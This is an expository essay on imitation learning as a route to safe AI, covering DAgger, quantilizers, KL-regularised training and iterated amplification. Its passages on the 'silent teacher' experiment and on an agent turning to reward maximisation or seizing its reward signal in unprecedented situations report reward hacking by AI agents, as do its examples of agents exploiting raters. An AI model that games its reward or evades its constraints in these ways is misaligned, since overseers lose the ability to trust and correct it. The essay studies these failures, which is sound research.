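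*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes the classical bound on this problem. Suppose the copy makes mistakes at a rate ε in the situations that the demonstrator meets, and the task lasts *T* steps. After its first mistake, the copy may be somewhere unfamiliar and get every later step wrong. A mistake at the first step can spoil *T* steps, a mistake at the second *T* − 1, and so on, so the total can grow with the square of the task's length. The theorem bounds the copy's extra loss, relative to the demonstrator, at *T*²ε.

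Ross and colleagues quote a formula for the expected number of mistakes in one sequence-prediction problem where mistakes compound. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it gives about 4.7 mistakes in 100 steps and about 284 in 1,000 steps. Without compounding, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 1.

Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The engineer trains a first copy on the demonstrator's runs and then lets the copy act. The demonstrator looks at the situations the copy reached and says what she would have done in each. The engineer adds her answers to the data, trains a new copy on all of it, and repeats the process. The careful driver thus supplies the missing examples of how to steer back from the edge.

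With enough rounds of DAgger, the extra cost is at most about *uTε*, where *ε* is the lowest average error that any single policy could have achieved on the situations met during training, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. On an open road, *u* is small because the demonstrator would be back in her lane within a few steps. On a cliff road, *u* could be as large as *T*, and then DAgger's guarantee is no better than cloning's.

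With DAgger, judgments about what is good stay with the demonstrator, because she only says what she would do. However, she also has to say what she would do in situations she would have avoided, and finding those situations requires letting a half-trained copy take control.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning's error need not grow quadratically with sequence length. The older analysis counted wrong actions step by step, whereas they analysed log loss over whole sequences. Minimising log loss means choosing the policy that makes the recorded sequences most probable. Longer sequences contain more evidence against a wrong policy, which offsets the greater opportunity for error.

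Rohatgi and colleagues restate the result in a convenient form. With *n* recorded sequences and |Π| candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's, the squared Hellinger distance (another measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the copy's sequences and the demonstrator's is at most

2 ln(|Π|/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ. The length of the sequence does not appear. If we score whole sequences between 0 and 1, the copy's average can fall short of the demonstrator's by no more than the Hellinger distance. With a million candidate policies and 1,000 recordings, the shortfall is at most 0.19 with 99% probability, whether the task has ten steps or ten thousand. Foster and colleagues tested this on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the shortfall did not grow with the length of the task.

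The result holds only when the learner uses a single policy for all steps. If it fits a separate policy for each step, the quadratic growth can return. When every step has its own reward, the total shortfall grows in proportion to the number of steps if the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation. If her choices are partly random, as people's are, it can grow quadratically unless she could recover from mistakes with little loss of reward. Foster and colleagues also prove that questioning the demonstrator during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on log-loss cloning without further assumptions.

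The most restrictive assumption is that the candidate policies include the demonstrator's own, which the block-stacking robot's do not. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors can compound again without this assumption. If the best candidate is at a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the demonstrator, cloning can end up at a squared distance of order ε²H on a task of H steps. For example, if the best candidate is almost perfect, at a squared distance of 0.0001, the clone could still be at roughly 0.1 after 1,000 steps. If the candidates give zero probability to something the demonstrator does, cloning can do arbitrarily badly.

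They also prove that every training rule that adds up a loss for each step has this weakness, including those that methods like DAgger use. The recordings contain enough information to avoid it, but the known way of extracting that information takes too much computation to be practical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth with length for one simple family of models.

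Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that is bound to make some mistakes has to try things out to learn which ones do the most harm. In the methods they study, the learner starts its practice from situations that the demonstrator reached. This can waste effort if the learner could never have reached them itself, as with a humanoid robot that can finish a backflip from the halfway point but can't get to that point. The researchers find that it helps to also start from situations that a less capable but achievable policy would reach, such as those in recordings of imperfect robots.

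Their learner picks the policy that minimises the largest shortfall from the demonstrator across a class of rewards. For a self-driving car, the class might include rewards for staying near the centre of the lane and for obeying speed limits, so the designer still has to list what might matter. If the blocks robot used this method and the class contained only a reward for a standing tower, stacking slowly 95% of the time would be as good as what the person does. If the class contained every reward between 0 and 1, the largest shortfall would equal the total variation distance, which is 0.95 whether the robot stacks slowly 95% of the time or always fails.

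### An imitator that asks for help

These guarantees assume that the task restarts, so that a driving program gets a new car after every crash. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, drop this assumption to cover cases like a sales representative who cannot restart a client relationship after a bad email. Their imitator learns while it acts and hands decisions to the demonstrator when it is unsure what she would do.

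The imitator starts with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator, each weighted by how plausible it is. Whenever the demonstrator chooses an action, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models above it, where α is a small number the designer sets. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any of the kept models assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to choose.

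Suppose three models of the refund clerk have weights 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and α is 0.1. The imitator ignores the third model because 0.05 is less than 0.1 × 1. For a familiar request, the first model predicts that the clerk will ask the manager with probability 0.9 and approve with probability 0.1, while the second predicts 0.8 and 0.2. The imitator asks the manager with probability 0.8, approves with probability 0.1 and calls the clerk with probability 0.1. For an unfamiliar request, one model might predict 0.9 and 0.1 and the other 0.1 and 0.9, so the imitator would call the clerk with probability 0.8.

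This design nearly fulfills the original promise. As long as the true model of the clerk is among those kept, the imitator is never more likely than she is to take an action on its own, because the minimum can't exceed her probability of taking it. This also means the imitator never does anything on its own that she would never do. The true model remains among those kept at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w, where *w* is its starting weight. If α is a thousandth of *w*, this lower bound is 99.9%.

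Calling the clerk adds a little risk, since she might take the bad action herself. If the imitator calls her with probability θ, an action that she takes with probability *p* happens with probability at most (1 + θ)p. Over ten steps with θ = 0.1, a bad sequence of actions could become up to 2.6 times as likely as if she had acted throughout. The calls therefore need to become rare, and the first theorem shows that they do:

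E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, the calls thin out, although they need not stop. If θ fell as 1/√t, for example, the cubes would have a finite sum, but the imitator would still call her about 2,000 times in the first million steps.

Cohen and colleagues also bound the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator, again provided that the true model stays among those kept. Over *t* steps, this divergence grows no faster than t^(2/3), so its average per step falls to zero. The promise depends on the direction of the divergence. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) points out that ordinary imitation typically makes only the divergence from demonstrator to imitator small.

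The divergence from copy to person is also better than total variation at detecting a higher risk of rare disasters. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* argues that we should worry much more if an event's probability rises from one in a billion to 1% than if it rises from 1% to 2%. Total variation is about 0.01 in both cases, but the divergence is 0.15 nats in the first and 0.004 nats in the second.

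To test the imitator, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the choices clearly stop fitting that client's tastes. The imitator began with about half a million possible models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked her for help about 487 times on average, or on roughly 4% of the clients' requests, and no client quit in any of 20 runs.

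The theorems guarantee far less than the simulation shows. If the models in this example start with equal weights, the bound on the sum of cubed calling probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, so the imitator could call the agent at every step without exceeding it. Another theorem bounds the probability of any event that is unlikely under the demonstrator. With these settings, it is informative only for events that the agent would cause with a probability below e^(−6 × 10¹⁹). The guarantees therefore don't explain the good performance in the simulation, and Cohen and colleagues say much tighter ones may exist.

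The guarantees also need the true model of the person to be on the list. The researchers admit that this is unrealistic in many settings, since any computational model of a person will differ from her somewhat. The designer must also set α well below the true model's starting weight without knowing that weight. The results on divergence and unlikely events also assume that the world responds to an action the same way whoever chose it, and that being called in does not change how the demonstrator decides. A client who writes differently to a machine would violate the first assumption, and a clerk who gets careless when the imitator calls her only once a month would violate the second.

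Nobody has run the imitator on a realistic task. The 2024 paper, which proposes using it to restrain a reward-seeking agent, calls the imitator intractable and says the tools for testing the proposal do not yet exist.

Asking for help is useful when a machine is unsure what the person would do, but not when it can predict what she would do and can't do it itself. Suppose the block-stacking robot followed the same rule and had an accurate model of the person. It would assign probability 0.95 to her building a fast tower, which the robot cannot do, and 0.05 to her dropping the blocks. If it called her whenever the rule required a fast tower, she would do at least 95% of the stacking herself, and the robot would only drop blocks.

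## Quantilized imitation: choosing among the better human-like actions

An agent that copies Ann perfectly books trips no better than she does. In 2016 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that could do somewhat better without searching for the best possible action. It ranks the actions a person might choose by a score and picks at random from the top few per cent. MIRI's *New paper*, which summarises the proposal, describes a quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser.

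### How a quantilizer chooses

A quantilizer needs a base distribution D, which gives the probability of each action and usually comes from human behaviour. It also needs a proxy utility U, an explicit score that only approximates what people want, and a fraction q between 0 and 1. The quantilizer goes down the ranking from the highest score until the actions it has collected have a combined base probability of q. It then draws one of them with probability

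Q(a) = D(a)/q.

If the last action only partly fits, it gets the remaining probability. Lower-scoring actions get zero. With q = 1 the quantilizer is a plain imitation learner, and as q approaches 0 it always takes the highest-scoring action the person might take.

Suppose Ann buys a standard train ticket for $60 on 50% of her trips, flies for $90 on 30%, and finds an advance train ticket for $40 on 19%. On the remaining 1%, she uses a fraudulent site that advertises tickets for $20 and delivers nothing, so she has to buy a standard ticket as well. Her booking program ranks the options by advertised price.

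| q | Chance of using the fraudulent site | Average advertised price | Average cost to Ann |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies Ann) | 1% | $64.80 | $65.40 |
| 0.5 | 2% | $51.60 | $52.80 |
| 0.2 | 5% | $39.00 | $42.00 |
| 0.1 | 10% | $38.00 | $44.00 |
| 0.01 | 100% | $20.00 | $80.00 |

Ann does best when q is 0.2. But the designers see only the advertised price, which keeps falling as q falls, so they could not tell from the program's figures when to stop lowering q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the general objection that a designer can keep adjusting a parameter for better apparent performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly.

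### What the cap guarantees

No action is more than 1/q times as likely under the quantilizer as under the base distribution. Actions above the cut-off are exactly 1/q times as likely, the one at the cut-off is at most that, and the rest have probability zero. Now let c(a) be any harm that the proxy leaves out, with c(a) never negative. Multiplying each probability by the harm and adding up gives

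Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

So the expected hidden harm rises by a factor of at most 1/q, even if nobody knows what the harm is. Ann loses an average of $0.60 a trip to the fraudulent site (1% of $60). With q = 0.1, the program's average loss is at most $6 a trip, and it reaches that limit because the site has the best score.

If a person would cause a disaster with probability 1 in 10,000, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would cause it with probability at most 1 in 1,000. The bound rises to 1 in 10 at q = 0.001 and to 1 at q = 0.0001, where it guarantees nothing. The real risk can be much lower than the bound. If the disastrous actions score badly, the quantilizer never takes them and is safer than the person.

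If the scores of a person's actions follow a bell curve, the top tenth averages 1.75 standard deviations above her mean and the top thousandth averages 3.37. Narrowing the choice from the top tenth to the top thousandth therefore raises the permitted risk a hundredfold but less than doubles the improvement in score.

Still, a quantilizer gets the highest expected proxy score possible under its cap. It starts with the best-scoring action and works down, making each action 1/q times as likely, the most the cap allows, until the probabilities add up to 1.

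### Ten choices in a row

The cap applies to each choice, and it can multiply over many choices. The clerk in the earlier example asks the manager about 90% of unusual refund requests and approves the other 10% alone. If a program copies the clerk with q = 0.1 and scores actions by how fast they close a request, it will always approve alone, because approving alone is faster and makes up exactly the top tenth.

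If the clerk decides each case independently, the probability of ten solo approvals in a row is 1 in 10 billion, but the program is certain to make them. Over ten choices at q = 0.1, the program can make a sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as it is for the clerk. This matters if the harm depends on the combination, for example if a fraudster needs ten unchecked refunds to empty the account. If each solo approval does separate harm, the total expected harm is only ten times the clerk's.

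The program could instead rank whole sequences of ten decisions and pick from the top tenth. Ten solo approvals would then have a probability of 1 in a billion, only ten times the clerk's. But the program would also gain less, approving on average about 2.8 of the ten requests alone, against the clerk's 1. Over 1,000 requests, it would approve about 117 alone, against the clerk's 100. A designer who wants the original bound to cover a long task therefore has to accept behaviour barely better than the person's at each step.

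*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes another way that ranking long plans can fail. If an agent's observed reward is wrong in a few situations, many different plans might collect their reward from the same faulty situation, and choosing at random among those plans wouldn't help. The paper proposes choosing among plans that draw their reward from different situations, but calls this version unsuitable for practical use because of the data and computation required.

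### Values from the person and values from the score

The proxy utility puts an explicit statement of what is good back into the agent's objective. Some of the values still come from the person, whose habits determine which actions are available and how much weight each one gets. The agent then uses the proxy utility to choose among those actions. With q = 0.5, a bad proxy utility can at most double the harm that the person's habits would do. With q = 0.001, the choice depends mostly on the proxy utility.

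This division can work well when the score is accurate for most actions but badly wrong for a few. Everitt and colleagues analyse a simple case in which the agent visits every situation, picks one at random from those with high observed reward, and stays there. If at most 0.1% of situations have a false reward and high rewards are common enough, the agent loses at most about 6% of the best possible reward. Under similar conditions, an agent that maximises observed reward can lose nearly all of that reward.

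Whether randomness helps depends on how it is added. Suppose one door leads to a good room and 99 doors lead to a room where the reward meter is broken and reads slightly higher. An agent that mostly takes the best-looking door and sometimes tries one at random will nearly always end up in the broken room. A quantilizer that picks between the two rooms goes to each half the time. But a quantilizer that picks among the 100 doors would do no better than the first agent, so the guarantee depends on whether the base distribution is defined over rooms or doors.

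In quantilized imitation, a person is supposed to settle this. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* (Jermyn, 2022) discusses the natural way to build such a quantilizer. A designer trains a language model on human writing, asks it how a good person would do the task, samples N answers and keeps the best. This makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was in the base distribution, because each draw produces it only with its base probability. The limit roughly matches the quantilizer's cap of 1/q, but a q of 0.001 takes about a thousand samples for each decision.

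Jermyn doubts that this is worth the risk. A single sample might come from someone who only believes he is good. As the designer draws more samples, the best answers may come from people more capable than anyone the model learned from, or from the model's imitation of a deceptive AI posing as a human biologist. He concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A commenter replies that the proper comparison is with agents that do not imitate anyone. That seems to me a sound defence of quantilizers over maximisers, but it gives no reason to prefer them to plain imitation.

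A quantilizer might also build something that isn't a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* notes that it has no special reason to preserve its own method in what it builds. MIRI suggests that a quantilizer will avoid handing decisions to a maximiser if doing so would be bizarre under the base distribution. This may be true of a copy of Ann, but a copy of a software engineer who runs optimisation programs every day would have much less protection.

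The idea remains mostly theoretical. *Quantilization*, a wiki entry on the forum LessWrong, describes it as more a theoretical tool than a buildable design. In a discussion on Forethought's newsletter, a proponent of risk-averse AI said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

### Hidden costs and hidden benefits

The 1/q guarantee assumes that the proxy leaves out only harm. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens when it also leaves out benefits. He writes the true reward as U + I, where U is the proxy score and I is a hidden reward that can be positive or negative. The designer knows only that the hidden reward averages at least −k over the person's own behaviour. Carey reasons that a good teacher may leave something out of the instructions but will then demonstrate it.

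If the hidden reward can never exceed some number c, a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

E_Q[U] − k/q − c(1 − q)/q.

In Ann's case c is 0 and k is $0.60, which gives the earlier bound. Carey shows that with an upper limit of this kind, some quantilizer always has the best guarantee, though its q may be 1, which means plain imitation.

If the hidden reward has no limit in either direction, only exact imitation keeps a guarantee, because any other policy takes some action more often than the person does and another less often. Suppose that each time the clerk asks the manager, the shop gains $1 from a caught mistake, and each time the clerk approves a request alone, the shop loses $9. The score records neither amount. The clerk asks about 90% of requests and approves 10% alone, so the gains and losses cancel out. A program with q = 0.5 approves 20% alone, which costs the shop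 an average of $1 per request. If both hidden amounts were a thousand times larger, the shop would still break even with the clerk but would lose $1,000 per request with the program.

In the intermediate case, where hidden losses have a limit but hidden benefits don't, quantilizers also can't improve on the best guarantee, which comes from either the imitator or the agent that maximises the score. For example, if no booking could have a hidden cost above $60, always choosing the lowest advertised price would guarantee Ann an average cost of at most $80, while copying her would guarantee at most $65.40. No quantilizer in between could guarantee less than $65.40.

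Whether it is reasonable to assume an upper limit on hidden reward depends on the task. The assumption is reasonable for buying a train ticket, which can turn out much worse than it looks but hardly much better. It is harder to defend for a manager's job, where a routine conversation may prevent a resignation that nobody knew was coming. Because that benefit was never recorded, nobody would notice that the quantilizer had stopped producing it.

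### Three games in 2019

Carey tested quantilizers on three games, each with a proxy that a capable agent could exploit. He trained the quantilizers by behavioural cloning on only the best-scoring human runs.

| Game | Human runs | Proxy | What was really wanted | What the proxy maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
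| Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot | 3,835 | Forward lean at the ankle | Keep moving forward without falling | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | A high score without trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers beat the proxy maximisers in all three games, but they beat plain imitation only in Hopper. There, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 scored well above the imitator, while those with larger q barely improved on it. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The paper's abstract mentions only that quantilization outperformed the baselines, which doesn't fit these results.

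Video Pinball was the only game with a theoretical guarantee, because its hidden reward could only be negative. But the guarantee covers an ideal quantilizer, and Carey's quantilizers had to learn from a limited number of recordings. The top 1% was about 38 runs in Hopper but only about 4 in pinball. The quantilizers' pinball scores didn't even clearly rise as q fell, so they probably failed to learn the better runs, rather than learning them and exploiting the score. These were small experiments with 2019 methods, so we can't infer much from them about a quantilizer built on a modern language model.

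### From quantilizers to language models

A quantilizer's distance from its base is easy to calculate. Every action it can take is 1/q times as likely as before (ignoring any partial action at the cut-off), so

KL(Q‖D) = Σ Q(a) ln( Q(a)/D(a) ) = ln(1/q).

This is 2.3 nats for q = 0.1 and 6.9 nats for q = 0.001.

Developers of language models commonly limit the same quantity. They first train a model to imitate human writing, then use reinforcement learning to maximize a reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the new model to the imitative one. The optimal model gives each action a probability proportional to D(a) × e^(U(a)/β). With β = 0.1, each extra point of reward multiplies an action's relative probability by about 22,000. In 2024, Cohen and colleagues wrote in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that all leading language models used a penalty of this kind.

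A limit on KL divergence is weaker than a quantilizer's cap because it restricts an average rather than the probability of each action. A quantilizer with a divergence of 2.3 nats from the base can cause the 1-in-10,000 disaster with probability at most 0.1%. Another agent with the same divergence could cause it about 32% of the time, if it otherwise behaved like the base. Any finite limit still rules out actions with zero base probability, because giving them any probability would make the divergence infinite.

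A learned base distribution rarely gives any action zero probability, because cloning barely penalises a model for adding actions the person would never take. If a model of the clerk gives a 1% probability to deleting a complaint, which the clerk would never do, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could delete every complaint and still stay within its cap. The KL penalty has the same problem, since it measures distance from the model and not from the clerk.

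### Why more data may not help

Cohen and colleagues (Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, 2025) prove that, for one idealised imitator, this problem hardly shrinks in novel situations even as the imitator sees more of the clerk's behaviour.

This imitator treats every computer program that predicts actions as a hypothesis about the demonstrator. A program's starting weight halves with each extra bit of length. The imitator reweights the programs in the same way as the one that asks for help, but its own prediction is the weighted average of theirs. No real computer could run it, but it represents extremely careful prediction that considers a very wide range of hypotheses.

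Suppose the imitator has ten years of the clerk's records, none of which includes a request in euros. Program A predicts that the clerk will always apply the usual rules. Program B predicts that the clerk will apply them until the first request in euros, and from then on do whatever earns an AI agent nearly the highest possible reward. We know that B is absurd, but it fits the records exactly as well as A.

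B is also not much longer than A. It adds a description of the triggering event, a description of the reward, a number that sets how much reward to aim for, and a fixed amount of code for finding a policy that gets it. If these additions take Δ bits, B starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of A's weight. Until a request in euros arrives, the two programs make the same predictions, so the evidence can't change this ratio. The same construction works for every other program that might describe the clerk, and together these altered versions hold at least about 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. For Δ = 20, that is about one part in a million.

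If an agent under a KL limit starts doing what B predicts when the request in euros arrives, its total divergence from the imitator over all its later actions is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats. When Δ is 20, that is 13.9 nats. As the agent keeps behaving like B, the imitator shifts its weight to B and predicts more of the same, so continuing adds almost nothing to the divergence.

This argument does not depend directly on the length of the records. More experience helps only because, as simple events occur for the first time, the simplest event yet to happen takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that this description length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of driving.

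The theorem is worrying only if nearly maximal reward is bad, for instance because the agent gets it by taking control of its own reward signal, and if the agent is clever enough to find such a policy. The bound may also be loose in practice, since Δ includes the code for a search over policies. If Δ were 500 bits, the agent would need up to 347 nats, far more than a tight limit allows. But an agent allowed 0.1 nats per token would accumulate that much in about 3,500 tokens, so a limit that looks strict per token can be very loose over the agent's lifetime.

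### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues also tested for the effect in a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the state of the art at the time and trained only to predict text. An agent played a teacher in a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral played the student. A second model rated how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward.

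The agent started from Mixtral's predictions and had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token conversation. The researchers first tried the usual constant penalty, but it was either too weak to matter once the agent found a good strategy or too strong for the agent to learn anything. They kept three agents with a 20-nat budget and three with a 10-nat budget, and discarded a fourth 10-nat agent that had learned too little.

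With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing back, and each empty reply earned 0.5 because it counted as neutral. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which made room for more empty replies. It used most of its budget on the first few silences, because after those Mixtral itself predicted more silence. The 10-nat teachers used theirs the same way but kept the student silent less reliably.

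GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations:

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. 10-nat teacher | 84.7% v. 15.3% | 71.0% v. 29.0% |
| Mixtral v. 20-nat teacher | 88.7% v. 11.3% | 96.0% v. 4.0% |
| 10-nat v. 20-nat teacher | 82.3% v. 17.7% | 85.7% v. 14.3% |

The 95% margins of error were between about 2 and 5 percentage points. Longer conversations did not weaken the effect, even though the same total budget then allowed less divergence per token. The 10-nat teachers were silent about as often as before, and the 20-nat teachers were silent more often.

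A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 in 22,026. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep answering a student with silence, so the agents were probably further from human behaviour than from Mixtral's model of it. A quantilizer that ranked whole conversations with the same model and reward could fail in the same way, because its cap is also relative to the model.

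This is good evidence that a reward can lead an agent to simple behaviour that a model of people fails to rule out, but it doesn't confirm the whole theorem. Cohen and colleagues note that the agent's policy in the theorem is simple because "get nearly the most reward" is a short instruction, whereas silence is simple for other reasons. The experiment also used only one reward and a few agents, and its conversations were not the unprecedented situations the theorem is about.

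### Using a more cautious imitator

Their remedy is to keep the KL limit but replace the base, an ordinary imitator, with the cautious imitator that asks for help. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any of its plausible models assigns. When the request in euros arrives, program A gives the reward-maximising behaviour almost no probability, so the minimum is tiny whatever B predicts.

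If the true model of the clerk is among the plausible ones, this minimum can't exceed the clerk's own probability, so for any agent π

KL(π‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(π‖clerk).

An agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the clerk. If the clerk would never delete a complaint, neither would the agent. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do".

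The cautious imitator is intractable, so several separately trained models might have to replace its list of plausible models. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a mistake could be catastrophic, because all of the models might miss the same possibility. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour could keep an agent from performing at the highest levels. The agent would also need help most often in unfamiliar situations, where people would gain the most from an agent that outperformed them.

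## Imitating a person who has AI help

An agent that stays close to what a person would do can't get far beyond her. Iterated amplification tries to get around this by giving her copies of the current model to consult, which is the amplification step. In the distillation step, a new model learns to imitate her working with those copies, so that one fast model reproduces the answers of a slower group. She then gets copies of the new model, and the two steps repeat. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for tasks that no one can do or judge alone, such as designing a transit system.

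### One question, two levels down

Suppose the person has ten minutes to say whether a city should build a tram line or bus lanes. She can't work this out alone, so she splits the question into parts and gives them to copies of the model. Each copy answers its part as she would if she had copies of the model to help her.

- Which design is better?
  - How useful is each one?
  - What does each one cost in total?
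    - What does it cost to build?
    - What does it cost to run each year?
    - How should we compare costs now with costs later?
  - What could go wrong with each one?

The copies at the bottom report that the tram costs $400 million to build and $10 million a year to run, while the bus lanes cost $150 million to build and $20 million a year to run. The copy with the cost question adds up 30 years of costs without discounting and reports $700 million for the tram and $750 million for the bus lanes. The person at the top weighs this against the other two answers and chooses the tram.

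At the start of training, the model answers at random, so the person is effectively working alone and can handle only small questions, such as a yearly running cost. Once the model has learned to copy those answers, she can use it to answer the question about total cost. After the model learns to do that too, she can compare the designs. Christiano and colleagues also train a second model to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers, so that she doesn't have to produce every training example herself.

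The finished model answers directly, without running the tree, and may get to the answer by a different route. But the work it stands in for can be very large. If every question splits into four, and the splitting continues for five levels below the top, the tree contains

1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,365

human-sized steps. At ten minutes each, that is about 228 hours of work. Ten levels would contain about 1.4 million steps, or more than a century of full-time work.

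### The ideal limit

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, writes Amp(M) for a person answering questions with access to a model M. Training pushes M towards Amp(M). If it succeeded perfectly, the two would be equal:

M = Amp(M).

M would then answer exactly as the person would if she could consult M, which answers as she would if she could consult M, and so on forever. Christiano calls this ideal HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger notes that training would reach it only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time.

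A commenter on Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) suggests that the equation probably has many solutions, some of them weird. For example, if the person always passes her question to a copy and repeats the reply, every possible model satisfies the equation. A tree with a bottom level doesn't have this problem, because the people at the bottom have nobody to ask.

### Where the values sit

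Christiano and colleagues say that the standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person combines the subanswers, which usually involves both facts and value judgements. In the tram example, nothing in the training scores transit designs, and she decides how much money a given amount of usefulness is worth.

But a copy lower in the tree makes another value judgement when it compares present and future costs. If it discounts later costs by 5% a year, the tram costs $554 million and the bus lanes $457 million, so the buses are now cheaper. The person at the top sees only the two totals, and may not know that anyone chose a discount rate or that the choice reversed the ranking.

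Designers can deal with some of this through instructions, for example by telling everyone to report any judgement that could change the answer. The instructions then contain values too, although in ordinary language and for a person to interpret. Designers could make the tree harmless by telling everyone to answer only arithmetic questions, but the instructions also have to leave it able to do something useful.

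Some of the tree's behaviour may come from neither the individual steps nor the instructions. For example, if a bad argument is so persuasive that everyone who reads it passes it upwards, it could determine the answer even though nobody in the tree intended this.

Hubinger's case for the ideal limit is that it contains only people. Designers can choose those people and control what they do, so they should be able to ensure that all the optimisation comes from the people and not from something like the spread of persuasive arguments. He presents this as a hope that depends heavily on who the people are and what policy they follow. The people would have to stay careful and well-meaning while answering fragments of questions whose purpose they may not know.

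The argument also holds only if the trained model comes close to the limit, including on questions unlike those in training, and has no aims of its own behind its humanlike answers. To guard against such aims, Hubinger adds inspections during training by a person with access to the model. The result is useful only if people can break hard tasks into easier ones. If a task needs an insight that no collection of ten-minute steps can reproduce, the tree might be safe but still fail at it.

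### From copying the helped person to pleasing her

The version described so far is called imitative amplification. In approval-based amplification, the person still consults copies of the model, but she uses them to rate answers, and training rewards the model for answers she rates highly. This is the approval rule described earlier, with a better-informed overseer.

Ought, a non-profit that tested these ideas with human participants, switched from producing answers to evaluating them in March 2019. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons. Checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Some experts and AI systems can already give good answers, so rebuilding their abilities out of small steps would be wasteful. Producing answers to interesting questions also required extremely large trees.

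Ought's remaining reason is the block-stacking problem again, since the model can't exactly match the person with AI help. Suppose the tree produces a 40-page report on the two transit designs and the model can manage only two pages. Imitation needs some measure of distance to decide whether a sound summary is closer to the original than two pages copied from the middle. A person rating the two would prefer the summary without needing such a measure. The problem gets worse as amplification succeeds, because the person with AI help gets further ahead of the model that has to copy her.

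The disadvantage of training on approval is that it rewards whatever gets a high rating. William Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, argues that imitation can have the same problem. He claims that with unlimited computing power and perfect distillation, both methods would give the answer that the person with AI help would rate highest, because the person being imitated could search every possible answer herself.

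In the discussion below the post, Wei Dai objected that if the helped person searches only a limited range of answers because she thinks a wider search is unsafe, an imitator should copy that restraint. Rohin Shah added that Saunders's version of imitation sounded like reinforcement learning, and that a real imitator would just train on the answers the helped person gives. Saunders replied that he meant imitation of someone who is free to do anything, including search. Designers could instruct her to search less, but it might be hard to keep the system capable that way, and someone would have to work out what a safe limited search is.

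Wei Dai later raised the problem of answers that exploit a flaw in the rater. Suppose one in a million of a model's possible answers is nonsense that would fool the helped person into giving it top marks. If she compares five candidates before answering, she will encounter such an answer about five times in a million questions, and a copy of her will do so at the same rate. A training process that tries ten million answers to one question will almost certainly find one, and will then make the model more likely to give it. Saunders agreed that this could happen and thought that both methods had the problem. He hoped that the rater could use more computing power as the number of samples grew, or reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one, but he gave no worked-out method for either.

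Imitation does better on these numbers as long as the person searches narrowly. Saunders's reply is strongest for tasks that nobody knows how to do without a wide search, because a faithful copy of the person would search widely too.

### Yudkowsky's challenge

In 2018, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, wrote a long critique of amplification, which MIRI published with Christiano's replies. Yudkowsky found the central idea exciting because he agreed that an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the person. But he doubted that the result would still be good if designers combined many copies, or if the copies were inexact.

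Yudkowsky begins his objection to combining copies with an analogy. If kind people carry out the individual steps of a computer program that none of them understands, their kindness doesn't make the program kind. He then imagines a system made of people who each work for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by the evening. The system somehow has to invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. None of these people could tell whether the system was using the method for good or ill. He calls such a system a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese text without understanding it.

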